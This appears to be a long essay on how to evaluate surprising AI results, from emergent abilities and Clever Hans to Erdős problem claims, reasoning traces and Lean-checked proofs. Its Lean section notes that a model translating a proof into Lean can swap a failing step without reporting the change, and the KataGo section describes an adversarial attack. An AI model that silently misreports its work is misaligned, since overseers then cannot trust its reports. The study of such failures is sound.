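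In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to detect that a sequence was repeating and supply the next item. Every run of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs of the smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs.

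The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a smooth measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the jump. At the same moment, some of the model's *attention heads*, the components that control which earlier tokens it draws on, also changed. One head had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to find what should be copied. When the researchers transplanted the new patterns of up to 16 heads into the copy saved just before the jump, it could do most of what the later copy could.

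This jump was real and had an ordinary explanation. The model had learned to locate what it had to copy. The tasks were simple and the largest model had only 410 million parameters, so other abilities may have more complicated causes.

### Predicting the next jump

A jump in scores that surprised people in 2022 might have been predictable with better measurements. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes PassUntil, a method that measures very low success rates precisely enough to predict from small models how often a larger one will solve a problem. In principle, an evaluator can measure these rates by letting the small model keep trying until it succeeds. A model that needs 10,000 attempts on average and one that needs 1,000 would both score zero on an ordinary test, but the second succeeds ten times as often, and that trend may continue in larger models.

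Another method is to fine-tune small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which fine-tuning made the jump appear at smaller model sizes, which suggests that the small models could have learned the task but had too little training on it. Researchers have also tried forecasting scores in two steps, first predicting loss from computation and then predicting the score from loss.

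These methods work best when developers change only the scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows simple laws under controlled conditions, but noisy metrics and differences in how developers train models frequently break the pattern in practice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that reliably predicting task performance remains a challenge. In October 2026, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

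Averages can hide a coming jump as well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews evidence that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow. The average then stays flat for a while, so it helps to plot easy and hard questions separately.

Some failed forecasts underestimate what models can do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. The earlier flat curve therefore reflected the limits of the models people had tried rather than a limit of the method.

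### What a jump says about the largest model

An evaluator who sees a sudden jump in scores has three separate questions to answer: whether the models' performance really changed suddenly, whether anyone could have predicted the change, and whether the largest model has the ability being tested. People often answer one of these and assume they have answered the others.

The largest model still has its ability even if the jump in scores comes from the scoring method. A model that gets 80% of three-digit sums right can usually add three-digit numbers, whether its accuracy per digit rose suddenly or slowly. The "mirage" in Schaeffer and colleagues' title is the sharp, unpredictable change, not the right answers. Someone who hears that emergent abilities are a mirage and concludes that the model can't add has made the opposite error to the one they were correcting.

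A real jump in scores on a task shows only that the model became much better at that task. A tiny network can go suddenly from guessing to near-perfect scores at adding hours on a clock face and be unable to do anything else. To learn whether a language model has a more general ability, an evaluator has to test it on other tasks, just as they would if its scores had risen steadily.

Many of the jumps may also share a cause. According to Krakauer and colleagues, Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that so-called emergent abilities come from *in-context learning* (using examples in the prompt) and from training that helps models follow instructions. Larger models are predictably better at using examples. If this is right, a list of 50 emergent abilities might largely reflect a single skill that improved steadily and became good enough for different tasks at different model sizes. The list would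 then be less mysterious, but a model that can do 50 tasks after seeing a few examples of each would still be useful.

Krakauer and colleagues think researchers have been using the wrong idea of emergence. In physics, a property is emergent when a new and simpler description of the system becomes possible. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and volume without tracking individual molecules, and nothing about this has to be sudden. For a language model, the corresponding evidence would be inside the network, such as a compact internal representation that explains how the model does many related problems. Berti and colleagues point out that an abrupt scaling curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and that most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list have not been tested by this standard.

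Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but they wouldn't call it intelligent, because it can't adapt its methods to new problems by analogy. They describe intelligence as doing more with less, and in 2025 they considered it unproven in language models. Many people would define intelligence differently, and a lack of it in this sense wouldn't change any test result. GPT-6 Astra would still have solved 49 physics problems on TheoPhysEval even if its methods turned out to be very wasteful.

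### Checking a jump

An evaluator who sees a jump can work through the following checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Look at the individual points.** A steep line between two models may only mean that nobody tested anything in between. If intermediate sizes or saved copies from training exist, test those too.
2. **Read what the small models wrote.** They may have given the right answer in the wrong format, or misunderstood the instructions. If so, change the prompt and run the test again.
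3. **Score the same answers in another way.** Count the wrong tokens or steps, or use the probability of the right answer. Work out what a model that knows nothing would score on the new measure, because improvement up to that level doesn't count.
4. **Give the weak models more attempts.** A score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts.
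5. **Repeat the training with other random seeds.** This is affordable only for small models. For large ones, a similar jump in another developer's models makes luck a less likely explanation, though it may occur at a different size.
6. **Test the largest model on new questions.** Use the standard that the job requires, which may well be all-or-nothing, and include related tasks. If the jump was in three-digit addition, try subtraction and longer numbers.
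7. **Forecast the next model's score before testing it.** Suppose a tenfold increase in size cut the errors per token from 10% to 5%. If the next tenfold increase halves them again, to 2.5%, the score on ten-token answers should rise from about 60% to about 78%. A score of 95% would mean that the model had improved faster than the trend, or that its errors now tend to fall in the same few answers, and counting the wrong tokens would show which.

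## Ruling out simpler explanations of a surprising result

An evaluator can measure a system's performance accurately and still be wrong about what produced it. The system may have seen the answers before, or someone may have unknowingly revealed them. The best-known mistake of this kind involved a horse named Clever Hans, and the experiments that exposed it are still a good model for testing AI systems.

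### Clever Hans

In 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, was showing crowds in Berlin a horse called Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read, name the day of the week for a date and pick out the wrong note in a chord. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely. Thirteen men, including a circus manager, investigated and found no signals of any familiar kind. They recommended further research and did not say that Hans could think, but many people took their report to mean that he could.

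*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that followed. Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist, first kept the answer from the questioner, who held up a card that only Hans could see. Hans had to tap the number on it. He got 8% of 49 such trials right, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers.

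So Hans needed someone who knew the answer. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out how he got it from them. Hans was right in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. With the blinders still on, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, so discomfort from the blinders did not explain his failures.

Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they bent forward a little to look at the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Observers with stopwatches checked whether the head moved before the horse reacted. It clearly did when Pfungst or a regular visitor named Schillings asked the questions, but the order was less clear with von Osten, whose movements were smaller.

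Finally, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. In 29 of 30 trials, lowering his head a little was enough to make Hans tap. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20 times. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse, tapping with his hand while people concentrated on a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for.

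Hans had a remarkable ability to detect movements that experienced animal trainers had missed. He wasn't doing arithmetic, though, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

### Rival explanations and their controls

Five simpler explanations account for many surprising AI results. Each predicts something that an evaluator can check.

| Explanation | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
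| Contamination: the training data contained the test questions or answers | Scores are much higher on old published questions than on new ones | Write new questions, or change the details of old ones |
| Shortcut: a cue gives the answer away | The system does well even without the essential part of the question | Remove the cue, and see how well a simple program does using only the cue |
| Human help: people supplied part of the result | The result depends on who runs the system | Keep full logs, and have someone who doesn't know the answer run it again |
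| Selective reporting: people announced only the successes | The announcement gives no number of attempts | Fix the list of tasks beforehand and count every attempt |
| Retrieval: the system found existing work that people took for new | The result closely matches an earlier publication | Search the literature and ask specialists |

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 published word problems right, but only 65 when someone changes the numbers. Contamination is a likely reason, unless the changes also made the problems harder. The evaluator can check whether they did by testing an older model whose training ended before anyone published the problems. If the older model scores about the same on both versions, they are probably about equally hard, and 65 is the better estimate of what the newer model can do.

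A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well after the numbers in a test problem are changed. Similarly, an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will do equally well on new photographs if the wolves in them are also standing in snow. A simple check for a multiple-choice test is to hide the questions and show only the options. With four options per question, guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right, so a model that still gets half right must be using something in the options themselves.

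A formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. Lean is a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof, but someone first has to translate the problem into it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of unproved conjectures about number sequences, warns that a mistranslated conjecture is probably easier to settle than the real one. A mathematician can check for mistranslation by reading the translated statement, which takes much less work than reading the proof. The developers of an earlier system did this for all 44 conjectures it had settled and found no mistranslations.

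When a company reports only its system's successes, readers can't tell how often the system fails, even if every reported success is real. Suppose two companies each announce that their system solved ten problems, but one system tried 20 problems and the other tried 4,000. Someone with a similar new problem should expect the first system to have about a 1 in 2 chance of solving it, and the second about a 1 in 400 chance. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

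### The model that supposedly taught itself Bengali

In 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that PaLM, a Google AI program, had adapted on its own to questions in Bengali without having been trained to know the language. The presenter described this as one of the field's mysterious "emergent properties".

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's own paper on PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that the paper put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. The training data contained 780 billion tokens, so even this small share came to roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali.

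A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, and had meant that nobody trained the model to translate or answer questions. That fairly described what the developers intended, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a stronger claim the year before, saying that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data with automatic tools and found 43,046 pairs of matching Bengali and English texts.

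Briakou and colleagues tested whether PaLM could translate only because it had seen translations. They trained smaller models with and without translations in the data, then measured how well the models translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing the translations lowered the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1. It lowered the score of a model with 8 billion parameters only from 24.0 to 22.2, so the larger model depended on them much less. Nobody repeated the experiment on the full PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, and the small models could hardly translate languages as rare in the data as Bengali. We therefore still don't know how much those 43,046 translation pairs contributed to PaLM's ability to translate Bengali.

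The same study found that the usual test had underestimated PaLM. When the prompt for a translation from English into Bengali named the languages in English, the output was in Bengali only about two-thirds of the time. When the prompt used each language's own name for itself, the output was in Bengali 99.5% of the time, and PaLM's score on another measure of translation quality rose from 27.8 to 43.5. PaLM could translate Bengali, although the broadcast was wrong about where that ability came from.

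### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, from minor puzzles to some of the best-known problems in his fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists over a thousand of them and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, The Decoder explains. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. The mathematician Mark Sellke, who had worked on the search, had described the problems more carefully as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus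 for Hype*. Weil later deleted his post.

Retrieval fully explained the October result, and it explained several later ones too. On Christmas Day 2025, two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted a language model's proof of problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts. Even people who audit lists of open problems miss existing solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove one after a second review because the literature already contained the answer.

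Finding existing solutions can also inflate a success rate. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and 13 of these are often counted as successes. Quanta Magazine describes four as newly solved and nine as having old solutions that the team found, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five and eight. By both counts, most of the 13 were not new proofs. Nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open, so dividing 13 by 700 does not give a rate of proving theorems.

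The same month, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, though there were similar results with similar proofs. Barreto and Price had helped by prompting the model to treat the problem as easier than it was, and Price usually had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each attempt. But Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he is very unlikely to have supplied the ideas in them.

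On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane. The model could not have retrieved the disproof, because nobody had published a counterexample and mathematicians generally believed the conjecture. It used known tools from algebraic number theory, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem before. Nine leading mathematicians examined the proof, and one of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top mathematics journal "without any hesitation".

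In August, OpenAI released solutions and advances on ten open problems from its model Astra, all with proofs checked in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. That is a success rate of about 9%, even counting partial solutions, and OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs by October 10. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

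Open problems vary in difficulty, so these successes shouldn't all be given the same weight. Tao warns, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem that stayed open for 50 years may have received only a few hours of attention.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The test compares the systems fairly, but it understates how many Erdős problems AI can solve. Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, and only from those still open in August 2026, after AI had solved many of the easier ones.

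### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was meant to let only AI agents post while people watched. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion, debated whether they were conscious and proposed private languages. Many observers thought they were seeing a culture arise without human involvement.

The obvious rival explanation was human help. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting while posing as an agent. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software that ran most agents activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Li traced six of the most famous episodes to the accounts that started them, and none was clearly acting on its own.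 Three had posted irregularly, one showed a mixed pattern and two had posted too little to classify.

Irregular timing doesn't show whether a person wrote the whole post, suggested a subject or merely started the program early. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either, because an owner can tell an agent in advance to behave like a prophet. A better experiment would run agents with neutral instructions on a closed copy of the forum many times and log everything. If religions kept appearing, human prompting during the run could not be the cause. The agents might still be imitating the forums and science fiction in their training data, which an experimenter could investigate by changing the setting and seeing whether the same themes came back.

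### The CRISPR-like enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In early October, the new system's function was still unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its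 own?* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's position that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

The dispute mixes a question about credit with one about capability. Even if the Copenhagen team found the system first, Claude's agents could have rediscovered it independently, and that would still be good evidence of what they can do. If someone told the agents which family of enzymes to examine, the result would show that they can carry out a large search, but not that they can choose a promising place to look.

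Complete logs would help most with the second question, because they would show who chose the databases, the search criteria and the candidates to pursue. Anthropic could also let an outside group repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude. If that model found the same system from a general instruction, leaked data and detailed guidance would both become unlikely explanations. Until someone publishes such evidence, an assessor should record the finding as real and the amount of human guidance as unknown.

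### Testing the simpler explanation

A simpler explanation can also be wrong. Many people attributed Hans's answers to fraud, but the laboratory experiments showed that honest people give the signal without knowing it. Von Osten believed that the horse heard the questions people spoke inwardly. Pfungst tested this theory too, and got correct answers without thinking the question.

A badly run control can also mislead. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as trials in which he couldn't see the questioner would have concluded that Hans was right about half the time without a visible signal, and might have dismissed the correct explanation, that he relied on seeing the questioner.

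Critics of an AI result sometimes say that the answer must have been in the training data. This suspicion is often reasonable, but nobody can search all the data for every possible hint, so the critic has to say what would count against it. Suppose an evaluator thinks memorisation and real ability are equally likely, and that a model has a 90% chance of scoring high on altered questions if its ability is real and a 5% chance if it has only memorised answers. A high score then raises the probability of real ability from 50% to about 95%. A critic who still blames memorisation needs a new reason, such as evidence that the altered questions were also in the data.

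Some surprising claims pass such tests. The owners of a border collie called Rico said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. In 2004, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues put the objects in one room and kept the owner in another, so that nobody could give Rico the kind of cue that explained Hans's success while he was choosing. Rico fetched 37 of the 40 objects they asked for, and they accepted that he knew the words.

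## Judging output that people cannot follow

An evaluator can rule out leaked answers and human help and still not know whether a system has achieved anything, because nobody can follow what it produced. The output might be a string of nonsense words, a page of garbled reasoning or a proof that runs to millions of lines. There are three main possibilities:

- It is noise, and nothing would change if someone replaced it with other noise.
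- It is a working code, which people can't read but which carries information that a system uses.
- It is a correct result that the reader can't follow.

An evaluator can test whether strange output is a code by altering it and seeing whether anything that depends on it gets worse. Testing whether the result is correct requires a check that doesn't depend on following the output, such as playing a game to its end to judge a strange move. Output that passes neither test could still be good, but its strangeness isn't evidence that it is.

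### Facebook's negotiating bots

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a paper by Facebook researchers and others, describes programs that haggled in English over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and couldn't see the other's. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then practised against a copy of itself and earned a reward for the points it won. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted from English, so the researchers stopped updating one copy. The other then had to negotiate with a partner that still wrote like the people in the data.

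That summer, news reports claimed that Facebook had shut the programs down because they had invented their own language. In a widely shared transcript, one bot writes that balls "have zero to me" and then keeps repeating "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that nothing had rewarded the bots for sticking to English, and suggested that saying "the" five times might become a way to ask for five of an item. He also pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they had no use for a private shorthand.

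An experiment could show whether the repetition was a code or a fault, which the transcript can't. Suppose two bots average 7 points each with their own messages. The evaluator reruns the negotiations, replacing those messages with ones from other negotiations. If the average stays at 7, the messages were noise. If it falls to 5, they carried information. The evaluator can then look for the meaning by changing how much one bot values hats and seeing which part of its messages changes. Even a working code could be very simple. With three books, two hats and one ball to divide, there are only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible demands, so 24 different messages would cover them.

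### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that made pictures from written descriptions, was bad at putting text in its pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, treated this garbled text as possible words. They asked for pictures of farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and typed the gibberish from the subtitles back in as a new prompt. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another phrase produced bugs, but only "sometimes", according to the abstract. When they joined the two phrases with "eating", they got pictures of birds eating bugs.

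Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried the prompts and replied on Twitter that the effect was much less consistent than the examples suggested, and that the phrase for bugs often produced other animals. Others noticed that DALL-E 2 splits unfamiliar words into fragments, and that "apo" and "plo" begin the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae. Later in 2022, the philosopher Raphaël Millière showed that people can make such words on purpose. He assembled "Uccoisegeljaros" from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and it also produced pictures of birds.

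Some of these strings do work as prompts, plausibly because they resemble real words, but that doesn't make them a vocabulary. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) found that DALL-E 2 didn't give even ordinary words a single role. Given a noun with two meanings, such as "bat", it could draw both at once, and an adjective could change an object it didn't describe. If real English words behave like this, it is misleading to say that a string of gibberish *means* "birds eating bugs".

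A fair test of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would compare it with other gibberish. The evaluator could generate 100 pictures from the phrase and 100 from each of 20 similar-looking invented phrases, then have someone who can't see the prompts count the bird pictures. If the phrase gives 80 and the others average 10, it has a real effect. The evaluator should choose the phrase before making these pictures, because anyone who tries hundreds of strings will find a few that seem to work.

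### Garbled reasoning

Many language models write working notes, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace sometimes contains stray foreign characters, clipped phrases or nonsense, yet still ends in a correct answer. Readers can easily suspect that the garbled part contains thinking too advanced for people to follow.

The unreadable text in one model's reasoning traces seems to have been mostly noise. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives examples in which random characters interrupt the trace, such as an Ethiopic letter in the middle of a remark about brackets. The characters were unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. Training could still make them more common, because it rewarded whole traces that led to right answers, including any gibberish in them. A pattern that survives training is therefore not necessarily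 useful.

Clipped phrases are sometimes just shorthand. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes models that adopted a telegraphic style when developers trained them to write shorter traces. The models wrote notes such as "cosine even, sine odd", which anyone who knows some trigonometry can read. The style largely disappeared when the developers went back to training for accuracy.

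In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether the content of a trace matters. They trained small models (half a billion weights each) to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and the path the algorithm found. A program can check such a record exactly, which nobody can do for pages of loose English. For some models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes so every record described the wrong maze.

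The models trained on swapped records found correct paths about as often as those trained on correct records, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained on correct records also wrote invalid records before correct paths. Further training that rewarded right answers raised the number of correct paths without making the records more valid, and the length of a record had little relation to how much computation the maze required. So a trace can look like the working behind an answer even when the answer doesn't depend on the trace's content.

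*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports results that seem to conflict with this. It tested models that had already learned to write traces, replacing each trace with meaningless filler of the same length before the models answered. With filler, every model's score fell to the baseline on a task that required combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. On a retrieval task, filler lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only 2 percentage points on small problems but by 80 points on problems four times the size.

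The two experiments tested different things. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the records that the models were trained on, and a model may learn to solve mazes internally whatever those records describe. *Ceiling of a Task* removed notes that a trained model had written for the problem it was solving. A model that can do a small problem in one go may have to write down intermediate results for a large one, as people do with long multiplication.

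Neither experiment isolated garbled passages. An evaluator could do so by cutting them out of 200 traces, letting the model finish each one, and comparing the results with those from cutting readable passages of the same length. Suppose the model gets 80% right with intact traces, 79% without the garbled passages and 60% without the readable ones. The garbled passages then contributed almost nothing to its accuracy. If accuracy instead fell to 60% without them, they mattered, and the evaluator could substitute garbled passages from other problems to test whether the specific characters carried information.

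Some evidence does link reasoning traces that are hard to read with better performance. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), researchers trained models on several kinds of trace and asked people to rate the traces. Those from DeepSeek's R1 model produced the most accurate models, but people found them the hardest to predict and understand. Traces generated by an algorithm were the clearest and helped least. However, R1's traces are also long and detailed, and summarizing them to make them easier to read removes some of the detail, so the experiment doesn't show that being hard to read made them useful.

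### AlphaGo's move 37

The result of a game is a clear check on output that experts can't follow. In March 2016 in Seoul, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo had learned to predict moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it combined what it had learned with a search through possible continuations.

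On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players generally avoided this because it invites the opponent to take solid territory along the side. One commentator called it a very strange move, and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, came to see the move as beautiful. AlphaGo's developers later found that the network trained on human games had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, but the search chose it anyway. Lee resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4 to 1.

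AlphaGo also played strange moves in game four, its only loss of the match. It responded badly to Lee's surprising 78th move. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after its mistake on move 79, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that baffled the commentators, and this time the moves really were bad.

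Someone watching live could not have told the two kinds of strange move apart by how strange they were. AlphaGo's record made it reasonable to expect that an odd move had a purpose, but its win in game two is weak evidence that move 37 was good, since it might also have won with an ordinary move. To judge the move, an evaluator could have a strong program play 1,000 games from that position with move 37 and 1,000 with the usual alternative. If AlphaGo's side won 60% of the games with move 37 and 50% with the alternative, move 37 was better, at least when that program plays out the game. A gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

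### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Later Go programs were even stronger, but a long record of wins can also mislead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The researchers trained a second program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against that copy, even though amateurs could beat the second program.

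The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

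KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions with newly trained attackers. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developer added more positions, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The extra training made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness, although people handle the same positions without trouble.

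KataGo is still far better than people at normal Go, but its victories over ordinary opponents tested it only against players who try to win in the usual way, and they hid a blind spot that none of those players had exploited. The attacker beat this superhuman program with moves that look senseless, but its victories show only that it can beat KataGo and programs with the same weakness. To rate a player in general, an evaluator needs results against many kinds of opponent, including some who are looking for its mistakes.

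### Proofs that nobody has read

A computer can check a mathematical proof if it is written in Lean. A fairly small program, the kernel, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to know why the author chose those steps.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published such a proof about the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method since 1965 has needed about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that, in the usual theoretical model, about N√(log N) operations are enough, give or take a very slowly growing factor, and that no method can beat N√(log N) by more than a constant factor.

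Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the Lean proof on an ordinary computer, which took about four hours. The proof had no unfinished steps and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Ikesan also tried a deliberately wrong version of the claim, with an exponent of 1/3 in place of 1/2, and the comparison program rejected it. Ikesan did not need to understand the 41-page paper to run these checks.

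People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Maier read the short definitions and found that they match the paper, but the Lean proof doesn't cover a further result in the paper about multiplying polynomials. People also have to understand what the statement implies. The theoretical model counts only additions of weighted values and ignores the time spent moving data around a computer, which dominates in practice. With a million samples, replacing log N (about 20) with its square root (about 4.5) would make even a perfect program only four or five times faster. The theorem correctly shows that the standard method isn't optimal, but it doesn't imply that medical scanners will soon be much faster.

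Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A version that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the false statement as well-formed, but wouldn't accept any proof of it. The post also reports that about 38 of the 290 Lean files OpenAI released with its October papers don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that they did, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

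The written explanation may also differ from the proof the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A model that translates a written argument into Lean can replace a step that doesn't work with one that does, without reporting the change. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement expresses it correctly. The assessor can then credit the system with proving the theorem, but not with explaining it correctly.

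The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it before this proof existed.
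2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, so a bug in one of them would not be enough to let an error through.

Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks. He says he has "no understanding of the proof, and nobody does", but is more confident that it is correct than he is about any other proof he has seen. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

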